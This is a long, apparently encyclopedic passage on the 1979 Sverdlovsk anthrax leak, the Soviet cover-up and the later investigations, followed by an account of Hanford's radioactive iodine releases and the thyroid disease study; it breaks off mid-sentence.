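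In mid-April the authorities began offering a vaccine to healthy adults aged 18 to 55. Sources differ on how many people had at least one injection.

| Source | People vaccinated |
|---|---|
| Guillemin | About 30,000 |
| Ilyenko's notes, as Hoffman reports them | 42,065 |
| Meselson and colleagues | About 47,000 (80 percent of 59,000) |

The vaccine came too late for most victims. Soviet physicians thought immunity took 12 to 14 days to develop, so someone vaccinated on 16 April would have had little protection until the end of April. Only four of the people known to have died fell ill after that. At least two people died despite being vaccinated during the campaign. The injections could cause a large ulcer and several days of flu-like illness, which discouraged some residents from getting further doses.

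Several other measures dealt only with the supposed source. Police stopped vehicles coming from the south and burned any uninspected meat. The authorities killed about 300 stray dogs and burned about 30 buildings where people might have slaughtered infected animals. Some local animals did have anthrax, so the meat controls may have prevented a few infections, but they could not help anyone who had already inhaled spores.

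Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, and workers laid asphalt on unpaved streets. These steps make more sense against spores that had settled outdoors than against bad meat, so perhaps someone in charge suspected the real cause. Or anxious officials may have ordered every kind of cleaning they could think of. Meselson and colleagues concluded that few people, if any, had inhaled spores stirred up after the first day, so the washing probably prevented few infections.

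The authorities told residents little of this. Alevtina Nekrasova, whose father died, told the Los Angeles Times that people sat at home with the windows shut, waiting for symptoms. The earliest printed warning that Soviet physicians later shared with Meselson was dated 14 April, 12 days after the release. Police supervised the burials and kept families away, and some relatives feared that the dead had been taken away for political crimes. According to Guillemin, distrust of the government also discouraged people from getting vaccinated.

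### The hospital records and the death toll

The KGB confiscated the hospital and public health records of the epidemic. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* repeats a report that the KGB destroyed most of them. The KGB kept the names and addresses of people who had died, and the Russian government used these in the 1990s to compensate their families.

Two doctors preserved other evidence. Abramova hid her notes and tissue samples from the KGB, and Ilyenko kept her notes at home because nobody asked for them. On 20 April Ilyenko had recorded 358 people ill and 45 dead. The 45 were probably all the deaths in the city so far, since the list that Meselson and colleagues compiled also contains exactly 45 deaths dated 20 April or earlier, though Hoffman treats them as deaths at her hospital alone. The 358 must include many people who did not have anthrax, unless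 the later investigators missed most of the survivors.

The last known victim died on 16 May. Soviet officials counted 64 deaths, and Meselson and colleagues counted 66, along with 11 survivors. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons program, heard that about 105 people had died, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

Guillemin gives good reasons to think the lower figures are nearly complete. Neither Abramova's hidden records nor the section of the cemetery set aside for the victims showed any sign of hundreds of deaths. When Yeltsin promised pensions to bereaved families in 1992, only four new families came forward. The count is least certain for Compound 19, where Meselson and colleagues did not interview residents, although Guillemin did question military officials about cases there.

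### The missing filter

The best-known explanation of the leak comes from Alibek, a former first deputy chief of Biopreparat, the civilian branch of the weapons program. He told PBS Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk* that workers at the compound had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. In his book *Biohazard* (1999), he adds that one shift had removed a clogged filter and left a note asking the next shift to replace it. The note went missing or nobody acted on it, and several hours passed before anyone noticed that the filter was missing.

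Alibek was repeating what others had told him. Given his senior position, he probably heard an account that circulated inside the program. A fault lasting a few hours fits the evidence that people inhaled the spores on a single day, but any other fault that the staff corrected quickly would fit it too.

Alibek's date for the mistake, Friday, 30 March, does not fit the movements of five anthrax victims. They lived and worked outside the affected area and had come to Compound 32 for reserve classes that began on 2 April, so they could not have inhaled spores there three days earlier.

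Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the Soviet program, cite Russian sources who blame a defect in the air-handling system. One of them dates the release to the evening or night of 2 April, which also fits poorly with the evidence from the reservists, because they went home every evening. Both accounts attribute the leak to failed ventilation, but they differ on when it failed and perhaps on whether a worker's mistake or faulty equipment was the cause.

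Later writers have often treated the filter story as fact. Wampler and Blanton attribute it to unnamed people involved in the Soviet program, so it is unclear whether they had a source other than Alibek. Guillemin cites his book and calls the missing filter only "one likely theory". She also mentions the possibility that the whole filtration system was old-fashioned and inadequate. In that case, the managers who kept it running would be more to blame than shift workers who forgot a filter.

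Officials at the institute said they had been working on a vaccine and knew of no leak. The Russian newspaper *Izvestia* reported that the head of the base killed himself, but Meselson had not heard this and could not confirm it. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the official archives are closed and that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the old program. If a maintenance log survives, it could settle the matter.

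### What an earlier warning could have done

If Alibek's account is right, staff at Compound 19 knew on the day of the release, before anyone fell ill, that a filter had been missing. Guillemin thinks the military may not have realised at first that it had caused a catastrophe. But one of the compound's employees fell ill on 7 April and died two days later, so by then its commanders had a strong reason to suspect a leak.

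The list of victims gives a rough idea of how much these days mattered. Meselson and colleagues found the date when symptoms began for 50 of the 66 people who died. The last column of the table shows how many of those 50 were still well at the end of each day.

| Date | What had happened | Dated deaths so far | Later victims still well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Spores had escaped | 0 | 50 |
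| 5 April | Sheep had begun to die | 0 | 48 |
| 9 April | City officials had called Moscow | 8 | 35 |
| 12 April | Burgasov had blamed meat | 25 | 23 |
| 16 April | Vaccination was starting | 42 | 14 |

When Burgasov blamed meat, at least 23 people who would later die had not yet developed symptoms. The Soviet physicians' figures are consistent with this, since 35 of their 96 patients came to hospital after 12 April. Antibiotics could have saved some of these people if officials had known who needed them.

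Giving antibiotics to everyone exposed would have been manageable. Guillemin estimates that about 5,000 people were exposed, far fewer than the authorities vaccinated. However, each person would have had to take the pills for weeks, and specialists in 1979 did not know this. They expected inhalation anthrax to appear within about a week, but some people in Sverdlovsk fell ill more than a month after exposure. Even with an honest warning, doctors might therefore have stopped the antibiotics too soon.

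*Quantitative Models of the Dose-Response and Time Course of Inhalational Anthrax* gives a median of 13 days between exposure and illness, based on 30 victims whose autopsies confirmed the disease. That figure probably overstates the time available for a warning, because Abramova began her autopsies only on 10 April and the sample leaves out many of the earliest deaths. In the longer list of 50, the median is about 10 days.

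Faster treatment may also have improved the odds for people who fell ill. Of the ten listed patients whose symptoms began in May, six survived, compared with five of the other 67. By May, doctors knew they were treating anthrax and patients knew it was in the city. But the comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the investigators had detailed records for five survivors who were in hospital in May and may have missed people who recovered in April.

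Guillemin counts 17 people who died without going to hospital even after the public health campaign had begun. She thinks they most likely dismissed their early symptoms. Leaflets dated 18 April listed fever and cough among the signs of anthrax, but they also warned people about meat bought outside the shops. Someone who had not bought such meat could easily have mistaken a fever and cough for a cold.

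## The dispute over the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, 1980 to the present

News of the epidemic reached the West about six months after it began. In October 1979 a Russian émigré publication in Frankfurt briefly reported that a germ accident had killed thousands somewhere in Russia, according to Wampler and Blanton. The first article to give the right place and month appeared in January 1980 in *Possev*, a Russian-language magazine in the same city. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) summarises the article, in which an anonymous informant described an explosion at a military site, a cloud of bacteria and roughly a thousand deaths. That was about 15 times the real number of deaths, and later investigators found no sign of an explosion. But the informant was right that the disease was anthrax and that it had come through the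 air.

### The American accusation

The CIA had heard similar rumours. In October 1979 it recorded an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths after an accident at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk, but considered the evidence too weak to attribute the deaths to a weapon. After the press reports, analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring of 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had visited the city.

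By mid-March 1980 most of the analysts had concluded that an accident at the military facility caused the outbreak. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee presented this view in a secret paper, *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The committee judged that the facility had held more of the agent than peaceful work could justify, and saw a "high probability" that the facility still had an active weapons program. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks had been involved but saw too little evidence that the facility was producing weapons in 1980.

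On 17 March the American ambassador raised the matter with the Soviet foreign ministry. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention were then holding their first review conference in Geneva, and the Americans wanted an answer before it ended on 21 March. They also went public at once. A State Department spokesman announced "disturbing indications" that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, according to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?*

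The Soviet reply came on 20 March, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) contains a translation. The foreign ministry said that an ordinary outbreak of anthrax had occurred among animals, and that people had caught the intestinal form from meat sold without veterinary checks. It denied imposing any quarantine and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to undermine the convention. The official who delivered the reply also complained that the ambassador's words had appeared in the press within a day. Meselson reports that some thought the leaks had ruined any chance of settling the question privately.

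In *US Rejects Soviet Anthrax Claim*, Beecher (1980) reported in the *Boston Globe* that by the end of March, Jimmy Carter's administration had decided to reject outright the Soviet explanation that contaminated meat caused the outbreak. But American analysts still accepted it in part. People had died over nearly two months, and specialists then believed that inhalation anthrax appeared within days. The analysts therefore supposed that the first victims had breathed in spores and that later ones had eaten meat from contaminated cattle.

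### Why the meat story persuaded scientists

In 1980 the CIA asked Matthew Meselson to review its evidence on the outbreak. He had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons and held a top secret clearance. The reports he read, mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, contained no sign of intestinal anthrax, which the American theory used to explain the later deaths. He came to doubt that the informants knew what they were talking about.

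Donald Ellis, an American professor who had been working in Sverdlovsk from mid-April 1979, had noticed nothing unusual, and this added to Meselson's doubts. It should have counted for little as evidence about the cause, because both governments agreed that an epidemic had been under way while Ellis was there and he had missed it.

Meselson had better reasons to distrust American claims about Soviet weapons. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan's administration accused Soviet allies in Southeast Asia of attacking people with a poison called yellow rain. Meselson helped to show that the samples were pollen-filled droppings of jungle bees (Wade, 1994, *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*). Much of the American evidence on Sverdlovsk was still secret, so outside scientists could not check whether it was any stronger.

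The Soviet side had published very little by then. A Soviet medical article of May 1980 described the outbreak without giving the number of patients or mentioning any deaths. That September a legal journal reported that two people had been convicted of selling meat from sick animals. In August 1986, under Mikhail Gorbachev's new policy of openness, Meselson finally met four of the physicians who had dealt with the epidemic.

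Their account of contaminated animal feed had precedents. Meselson lists 2,607 outbreaks of livestock anthrax in the Soviet Union between 1971 and 1980. In 1952, hundreds of pigs in and around Ohio caught anthrax from one badly sterilised load of bone meal. In 1927, infected sausage apparently killed 27 people in the Russian city of Yaroslavl.

The dates also fitted. According to Meselson's memo on the meetings, the feed went on sale on 25 March 1979, the first animal fell ill on 29 March and the first patients reached hospital on 4 April. The physicians said that anthrax took two or three days to develop in animals that had eaten contaminated food, and three to five days in people. They also said they had found the same strain in the feed, the meat and the victims, a result Meselson had to take on trust. Their tests compared only the capsule around the bacterium and its effect on mice, and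 were probably too crude to tell one local strain from another.

The most persuasive evidence was a set of 14 colour photographs from the autopsies. They showed bleeding in the victims' intestines, while the inner surface of the lungs looked undamaged. Doctors could not tell from the symptoms whether the victims had eaten the spores or breathed them in, because the bacterium's toxin causes much the same illness either way.

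The physicians also offered an explanation for why only one patient was a child, even though families normally share food. They said that families saved scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work, and that schools served only inspected meat.

In April 1988 three Soviet doctors presented this case to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. That September, Meselson called their account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks and urged the next administration to review the American version. Some of the other scientists were more cautious. In 1994 Meselson and colleagues recalled that those of them who had attended the presentations thought the case plausible but wanted more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of cases. In 1989, however, Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the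 Soviet explanation.

Meselson had been right about several weaknesses in the American case, but he gave too much weight to a detailed story that came almost entirely from one source. Burgasov had announced the meat explanation in 1979, and the doctors who presented it in 1988 included him and two others who had worked under him on the outbreak. When Meselson's hosts were asked what the military facility in Sverdlovsk was for, Burgasov referred the question to the defence ministry.

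### Journalists, Yeltsin and the generals

Besides the epidemic, Soviet leaders had a whole biological weapons program to hide. Documents that Hoffman (2010) published through the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that they were debating the program's cover-up in the last years of the Cold War.

Soviet journalists began to challenge the official story in 1990. Sergey Parfenov in the magazine *Rodina* and Natalya Zenova in the newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* called for an investigation. Over the next two years, Sverdlovsk doctors told the Russian press that they doubted contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

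Late in 1991 Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, ordered his adviser on ecology and health to find out what had caused the epidemic. In February 1992 he privately told President George Bush that the Americans had been right about the accident and the treaty violation. He said so publicly in a newspaper interview on 27 May, citing the KGB's admission.

Yeltsin's admission was more credible because it embarrassed him as well as the army. He had run the region during the epidemic and had said nothing about it in public for 13 years. But he was repeating what the KGB had told him, and he gave no details of the accident.

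Yeltsin's officials contradicted him within months. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who headed the president's committee on chemical and biological disarmament, said in September 1992 that he doubted the infection had come from the military facility. He promised that the committee would investigate, but more than two years later it had published no results.

### What the autopsies showed

Meselson took a team of scientists to the city for two weeks in June 1992. Officials there were still nervous. In May, Sergei Borisov, a professor at Ural State University who was arranging the visit, had advised Meselson to bring written permission from the Russian government, explaining that people in the city still felt bound by the prohibitions of 1979.

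Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, the two pathologists, had concluded from the notes and tissue they had kept that the victims had inhaled the spores, and they had submitted papers arguing this to a Russian journal before the visitors published anything. They then re-examined the preserved organs with David Walker, an American pathologist, and Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated patients in 1979 and was one of the four physicians Meselson met in Moscow in 1986. Their joint paper, *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (1993), appeared in the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

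Their argument depends on where the infection began. Lymph nodes filter fluid from nearby tissue, so inhaled spores reach the nodes in the chest, while swallowed spores should damage the nodes beside the intestines. The bacteria later enter the blood and can harm almost any organ, so intestinal damage alone does not show that someone ate infected meat.

| Finding | Victims, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Bleeding and dead tissue in the chest lymph nodes | 42 |
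| Bleeding in the lining of the stomach or intestines | 39 |
| Bleeding in the membranes around the brain | 21 |
| A patch of pneumonia where the spores had apparently entered | 11 |
| Inflamed lymph nodes beside the intestines | 9 |

The table shows how the photographs of 1986 could be genuine and still mislead. Nearly all the victims had bleeding in the gut, but the bacteria had mostly reached it through the blood. Meselson wrote in his memo that he was not a specialist in the relevant fields. He also recorded there that the photographs showed black, dead lymph nodes around the lungs as well as the intestines, but his 1988 article mentioned only the nodes that drain the intestines.

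The pathologists lacked a good comparison because nobody had published a similar set of autopsies on people known to have caught anthrax from food. In August 1992 Meselson asked Abramova and Grinberg (1992) whether any Russian study showed that intestinal anthrax leaves the chest unharmed, and the question was still on his list in November. In *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, Meselson (1993) acknowledged the gap but called the findings "strongly indicative" of inhalation. The autopsies could show how the victims had caught the disease, but not where the spores had come from.

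### Mapping the victims

To find the source, the team had to work out where each victim had been in early April 1979. They didn't have the confiscated hospital records, so they started with the government's compensation list, which named 68 dead, and checked it against gravestones, autopsy notes and hospital lists.

The investigators removed three people from the list because their preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man whom the pathologists had examined. This gave 66 deaths and, with 11 survivors, a total of 77 patients.

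Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead and with nine survivors or their families. She asked where each patient had lived and worked, and where else they had been before falling ill. The team eventually identified both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, including some survivors.

The investigators then mapped the probable daytime location of each of these 66 patients. They placed most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at their homes. Fifty-seven patients fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked outside the strip but lived in it.

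That left six patients. Three, a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker, had jobs that could have taken them into the strip. Of the other three, one was working temporarily in the district, one was on holiday, and the investigators knew too little about the third.

The cases of the five army reservists who caught anthrax helped establish the date. Relatives and friends said that the men's classes at Compound 32 began at 8.30 a.m. on 2 April, and one diary confirmed it. The first patients in the city fell ill on 4 April.

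Meselson and colleagues then checked the wind direction, which the airport had recorded every three hours. Between the start of the classes and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the line of cases only on 2 April, when it came from the north-northwest from 4 a.m. until 7 p.m. Such winds made up less than 2 percent of the airport's reports for the rest of the month.

Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages south of the city, the farthest being Abramovo, 50 kilometres from the compound. Abramovo lost seven sheep and a cow, each with a different owner, and residents said that nobody there had caught the disease. The affected villages and the human cases formed a single line that matched the wind direction on one day. Bad feed could have killed the animals, but it would not explain this pattern.

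The Soviet account could still have been true if animals had been dying of anthrax before 2 April. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered in the village of Rudniy on 28 March and another that died in Abramovo on 3 April, but the investigators found no record that either had been diagnosed with anthrax. The earliest animal deaths with a documented anthrax diagnosis were on 5 April.

The distribution of cases at the ceramics factory also fit the airborne explanation better. The Soviet doctors had blamed the cases there on an infected carcass that the factory had sold to its workers. Of the 18 factory employees among the patients, 10 worked in one large building with about 450 people. That was about 2 percent of the building's workers, compared with less than 1 percent in the rest of the factory. Meat on sale to everyone should not have caused a higher rate in one building, although with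 so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

The theory of a single release also had to account for deaths spread over six weeks. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, one person who later died stayed well for 43 days, far longer than the two to six days specialists had expected. But experiments on monkeys in the 1950s and 1960s had already shown that spores could stay alive in the lungs for many weeks, so the American analysts had not needed to attribute a second wave of deaths to contaminated meat.

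The new evidence showed that each government had been wrong about something.

| Question | Soviet account | American account in 1980 | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did people catch it? | Eating or handling meat | Breathing spores, then eating meat | Nearly all by breathing spores |
| How many died? | 64 | Apparently hundreds | 66 |
| Who ran the response? | Civilians | Almost entirely the military | Civilians |
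| Did people at the military sites catch it? | No military personnel | Not a main point | Ten residents of the two compounds died |

The Americans were right on the most important point, that the spores had escaped from Compound 19. Meselson now agreed and, according to The Moscow Times' *anthrax probe points to military lab*, called the results "definitive proof". Wade credited him with publishing a conclusion opposite to the one he had favoured.

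It is still unclear why none of the 77 patients was younger than 24. This is as hard to explain by a cloud of spores as by infected meat. Meselson and colleagues suggested that few young people may have been in the cloud's path, or that older people were more vulnerable. They noted that earlier outbreaks of inhalation anthrax in Russian villages had also spared the young.

The team also could not fully account for the skin infections. The Soviet doctors had reported 17 cases, all among people from the outskirts who had butchered animals. The team found only two survivors who described skin anthrax, one on the neck and the other on the shoulder. One lived in the strip downwind of the compound, and the other worked there. Abramova and Grinberg wrote that they did not know whether there had been 17 cases and wanted the claim left out of their paper.

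### What happened inside Compound 19

The map shows where the spores came from, but not why they escaped or what the staff were doing with them. Meselson and colleagues ended their study by saying both questions were still open. The wind and the victims' movements would have been the same whether a worker had forgotten a filter or a machine had failed.

They also could not show that the compound had been making weapons rather than doing the defensive research that the convention allows, so the amount of material that escaped was important. Meselson's team estimated less than a gram, which might be consistent with defensive research. American specialists thought it must have been pounds, and one of them, William Patrick, said he and other experts "hooted" when Meselson presented his figure.

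The amount released is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a plant can hold a large amount of a substance and lose only a little. Better evidence comes from people who knew the program. Ken Alibek said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and Yeltsin admitted that the country had run an illegal weapons program. Wade also objected to the research theory, asking why Moscow had spent years spreading false information instead of explaining the accident if it had happened during permitted research.

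Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, extracted DNA from the preserved tissue of two victims. Formalin had broken the DNA into short fragments, and only about 1.2 percent of what they sequenced came from the anthrax bacterium rather than from the patients, but that was enough to cover 99 percent of a reference genome.

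The researchers compared the Sverdlovsk strain's genome with those of 193 other strains. It belonged to a group of mostly natural strains from Eastern Europe, and its closest relatives were two vaccine strains, one of them Russian. The researchers also looked for mutations linked to drug resistance and for pieces of DNA that genetic engineers commonly leave behind, and found neither.

This rules out the idea that the victims were infected with an engineered strain, at least in these two cases. It does not support the tainted-meat explanation, because the Soviet program had taken its weapons strain from nature, according to Sahl and colleagues. An escape from Compound 19 and an outbreak on a farm could therefore both have involved a natural strain. A more direct test would compare the victims' bacteria with the compound's 1979 stocks and with samples from the dead animals. Meselson had listed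 both among his requests in November 1992.

### Russia's later position

The Russian military did not accept Yeltsin's admission. In a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton reproduce, Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, deputy head of the defence ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, said professionals laughed at the press accounts. He said the compound held only a few ampoules of anthrax in 1979, for testing vaccines.

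Yevstigneyev argued that all the deaths from a single release would have occurred within two or three days, but some people developed inhalation anthrax long after they were exposed. He also said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's own list of the dead includes five people who lived in Compound 19.

His strongest argument was that foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax in the victims, which would be surprising if all the spores had come from one batch. An American laboratory had reported signs of several strains in 1998. Sahl and colleagues found no mixture in the two victims they studied but could not rule one out in the others. A mixture would count equally against the original Soviet explanation, because the doctors had said that the feed, the meat and the victims all carried the same strain.

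Yevstigneyev offered two alternatives to a leak. The first was that a brick factory had burned infected cows and released spores through its chimney. The wind blew from the north and people in Compound 19 were among the victims, so the chimney would have had to stand at the compound or north of it. The second was that someone had spread anthrax to discredit the institute. He said a computer analysis had rated sabotage the most likely cause, but he offered no physical evidence for it in the interview.

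Other Russian officials have supported the accident account. Andrei Mironyuk, who headed the Special Department of the Ural Military District, described an accident in the magazine *Ural* in 2008, according to an article in The National Interest. The article also says that Russia still treats the cause as an open question and that some officials still blame tainted meat. The article is not a careful source, since it calls the Soviet program chemical, but its description fits what Russian generals had been saying since 1992.

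Besides making his admission, Yeltsin decreed larger pensions for the families. Nearly ten years later, Wampler and Blanton wrote that the extra money had apparently never arrived.

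## Hanford's records and the radiation health studies, 1986 to the present

Hanford's neighbours learned of the Green Run because a newspaper and two campaign groups asked for the plant's old monitoring reports. They had waited nearly three times as long as the people of Sverdlovsk, whose president admitted after 13 years that the military had caused the epidemic.

The newspaper was the Spokesman-Review in Spokane, northeast of Hanford, and its reporter was Karen Dorn Steele. She later told the story in The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission*. In October 1983 the Reagan administration restarted PUREX, a 1956 reprocessing plant, to make plutonium for new weapons. The next year an engineer there called her to say the plant was dangerous.

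According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Karen Dorn Steele's Interview*, from 2019, the engineer said that 40 kilograms of plutonium were missing and told Dorn Steele which reports to request. An FBI agent came to the newsroom to ask why she wanted them. The reports confirmed the tip. A month after she published the story, officials gave the press its first tour of PUREX.

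### The downwinders

In 1985 Tom Bailie, a farmer from Mesa, across the Columbia River from Hanford, spent a day and a half driving Dorn Steele around to meet his neighbours. Leon and Juanita Andrzejewski had been marking local cancers and heart attacks on a map. Other farmers described lambs born mummified in early 1962. A chemist who had worked for the water district in Pasco said he had been told in confidential memos not to drink from the Columbia or irrigate crops with it. He had kept quiet because he would have lost his job.

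Dorn Steele's first article about the farmers, on 28 July 1985, called them "the Hanford downwinders", and the name stuck. Hanford's top radiological safety officer told her that the Energy Department had not studied people outside the site and would not expect to find anything if it did.

The farmers' map could not show that Hanford had made anyone ill, because any farming district will have cancers and heart attacks over 30 years, and nobody knew how many to expect in this one. But the department had no studies to support its reassurance either. Both sides lacked figures for how much radiation had reached the farms, and many of the records that could supply those figures were still secret.

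That autumn the Spokesman-Review, the Hanford Education Action League and the Environmental Policy Institute in Washington, DC, prepared requests for monitoring reports going back to the 1940s. The government argued in court that releasing them might reveal the secret of the bomb. The newspaper replied that it wanted to know what had escaped from the plant, not how to build a weapon.

The Energy Department gave in and began releasing Hanford's records early in 1986. Dorn Steele dates the first release to February in one account and March in the other, and puts it at 15,000 or 19,000 pages. Archives West's *Hanford Litigation Office records, approximately 1950-2015* gives a larger figure of about 40,000 documents, which probably includes later batches.

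Hanford's manager, Michael Lawrence, told a press conference that operations had been safe since 1970. When reporters asked about the three decades before that, he said he would let the public decide. Washington State's Nuclear Waste Board had its own committee reviewing the documents that year.

Dorn Steele and Tim Connor, of the Hanford Education Action League, started with the records from the 1940s. Connor found a report dated 19 December 1949 with a map of a huge plume of iodine, and Dorn Steele broke the story of the Green Run. Getting the rest of the papers on it took about seven years and another court case. Those papers showed that aircraft had tracked the plume and that rain had brought iodine down on Walla Walla, where some cows were still grazing in December.

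The newspaper also added up the routine releases and got a total of nearly a million curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1957. The later estimate of 740,000 curies is about a quarter lower, but still at least 30,000 times what escaped in 1979 from the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, where the authorities impounded milk from nearby dairies.

People began to reconsider old illnesses. June Casey had started at a college in Walla Walla in the autumn of 1949, and by Christmas she was exhausted and her hair was falling out in clumps. She first read about the Green Run in 1988. The documents gave her a possible cause but did not confirm it. Radiation can cause hair loss, but this generally takes a dose to the scalp of around 300 rad, far more than a passing plume would have given her. Radioactive iodine can also damage the thyroid, which affects the hair, though usually over months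 or years.

In 1990 the energy secretary, James Watkins, acknowledged that the releases had been large enough to endanger people's health. Congress had ordered a study of thyroid disease in 1988, according to Friedman (2001) in *Risk Communication, the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study and Draft Reports*, though Dorn Steele treats Watkins's acknowledgment as the start of the government's health studies.

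### From the stack to the thyroid

The researchers first needed to know how much radiation each person's thyroid had absorbed. Hanford's staff could have measured this at the time. Karl Herde had held a probe against the necks of farm animals in 1946, and a similar instrument could have detected radioactive iodine in a child. But by 1986 the iodine had decayed, so the researchers had to calculate the doses.

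The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did this in the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction, under a technical panel chaired by John Till. The calculation followed the iodine through six stages:

1. Plant records gave the amount of iodine that left the stacks.
2. A model of the weather estimated where the wind carried it and how much settled on the ground.
3. Another model estimated how much stayed on the grass as the iodine decayed and as wind, rain and new growth reduced its concentration.
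4. The cow's diet, and the share of its iodine that passes into milk, gave the contamination of the milk.
5. Interviews with parents supplied where each child had lived and how much milk the child drank.
6. A model of the body converted the iodine swallowed into a dose to the thyroid.

For milk, the dose from a single day's drinking is roughly

$$D = g \times r \times f \times m \times k$$

Here $g$ is the iodine on each kilogram of grass, $r$ is how many kilograms the cow eats in a day, and $f$ is the fraction of the cow's daily iodine that appears in each litre of milk. The child drinks $m$ litres a day, and each curie swallowed gives the thyroid a dose of $k$. By standard values, $k$ is about eight times as large for a one-year-old as for an adult, mainly because the child's thyroid is smaller. The total dose is the sum of these daily doses, plus smaller contributions from other food and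 the air.

The terms are multiplied together, so an error in any of them causes a proportional error in the dose. The National Academies advise the US government on science, and their panel's *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report* (2000) identifies the main errors.

| What was uncertain | How uncertain | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine released | Critics' points, if all correct, would add about 30% | Everyone |
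| Share of a cow's iodine that reaches milk | Perhaps twice too high | Everyone |
| Milk each child drank | Parents were recalling habits of 40 to 50 years earlier, and 38% of participants had nobody to interview | Each person differently |
| Time spent outside the area | Counted as zero dose | People who had moved |
| Fallout from bomb tests | Only partly analysed, but probably varied little between participants | Everyone |

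The panel judged the method sound on the whole. Where the laboratory could compare its results with measurements, the two generally agreed to within a factor of two or three.

### Who got ill

Scott Davis, Kenneth Kopecky and Thomas Hamilton, of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle, led the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study for the CDC. The study took nine years and cost $18 million. They chose people born between 1940 and 1946, who were small children when Hanford released most of its iodine. They included everyone born in the three counties where they expected the highest exposure, and a random sample from four counties where they expected less.

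The team started with 5,199 names and traced and examined more than 3,400 people. Thyroid specialists felt each person's neck, technicians made ultrasound scans, and laboratories tested the blood. None of the examiners knew the participants' doses. *Hypothyroidism after radiation exposure*, a review of research on underactive thyroids, gives an average published dose of 17 rad for 3,440 people, with a median of about 10 and a maximum of 282.

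If iodine had caused much of the disease, people with higher doses should have been ill more often, but they were not. The review reports that 11.7 percent of the women and 3.7 percent of the men had an underactive thyroid, with no significant link to dose. The p-value was 0.61, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong 61 percent of the time. For autoimmune thyroiditis, in which the immune system attacks the gland, the p-value was 0.91. A 2024 study of the Windscale fire, *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, reports 19 thyroid cancers in the Hanford group, with little evidence that radiation had raised the rate.

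*JAMA* published the results on 1 December 2004, according to the Health Physics Society's *Society News Archive* (2004). The study found that people who had received little radioactive iodine had thyroid disease about as often as those who had received more. More than one woman in ten had an underactive thyroid, so people in any large family or small town would know several. The results are therefore consistent with the accounts of farmers who saw thyroid disease all around them.

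### The draft of 1999

The team gave the CDC a draft on 30 September 1998. Residents who distrusted the government wrote to ask for the draft's release, and some feared that the CDC would change the findings. Lawyers in a case against Hanford's contractors subpoenaed the draft. The CDC brought the release forward to 28 January 1999, before the National Academies had reviewed the work.

According to Friedman, a journalism professor who served on the Academies' panel, officials wanted everyone to hear the results together, so they imposed a blackout that excluded even the study's own citizen advisers. *The New York Times* published the findings the day before the planned release. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study* describes a protest to the CDC in which citizens complained that, after following the study for years, they had learned the results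 from the newspaper.

The investigators told the public that the study was "very powerful" and later called its findings "clear and unequivocal". They said people should feel relieved. They did not discuss how uncertain the doses were, and their analysis of that uncertainty was not yet working. One of them explained that focus groups had advised against giving technical information.

Some CDC staff thought the wording too strong, but they left it alone because residents had demanded an unaltered report. Decades of secrecy had made people suspicious of official editing, and that suspicion helped an overconfident message reach the public. The same evening, the CDC announced that it would recommend changing its plans for medical monitoring in the region, and people naturally connected it to the report.

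The Academies' panel praised the interviews, the examinations and the choice of participants. It objected to the claim about statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Under their own assumptions, the investigators should have expected about 34 thyroid cancers, 19 that would have happened anyway and 15 from Hanford's iodine, but the draft reported 20.

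This evidence against those assumptions is weaker than it first appears. If the true average were 34, a count of 20 or fewer would occur less than 1 percent of the time, but the 19 is itself an estimate. Thorough screening finds cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed for years, so nobody can say exactly how many to expect among people who have had an ultrasound scan. The team therefore relied on comparing people with different doses.

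That comparison is vulnerable to errors in the doses. Suppose the researchers' figure for each person is the true dose plus a random mistake, such as a parent's wrong memory of how much milk a child drank. The apparent effect of radiation then shrinks to

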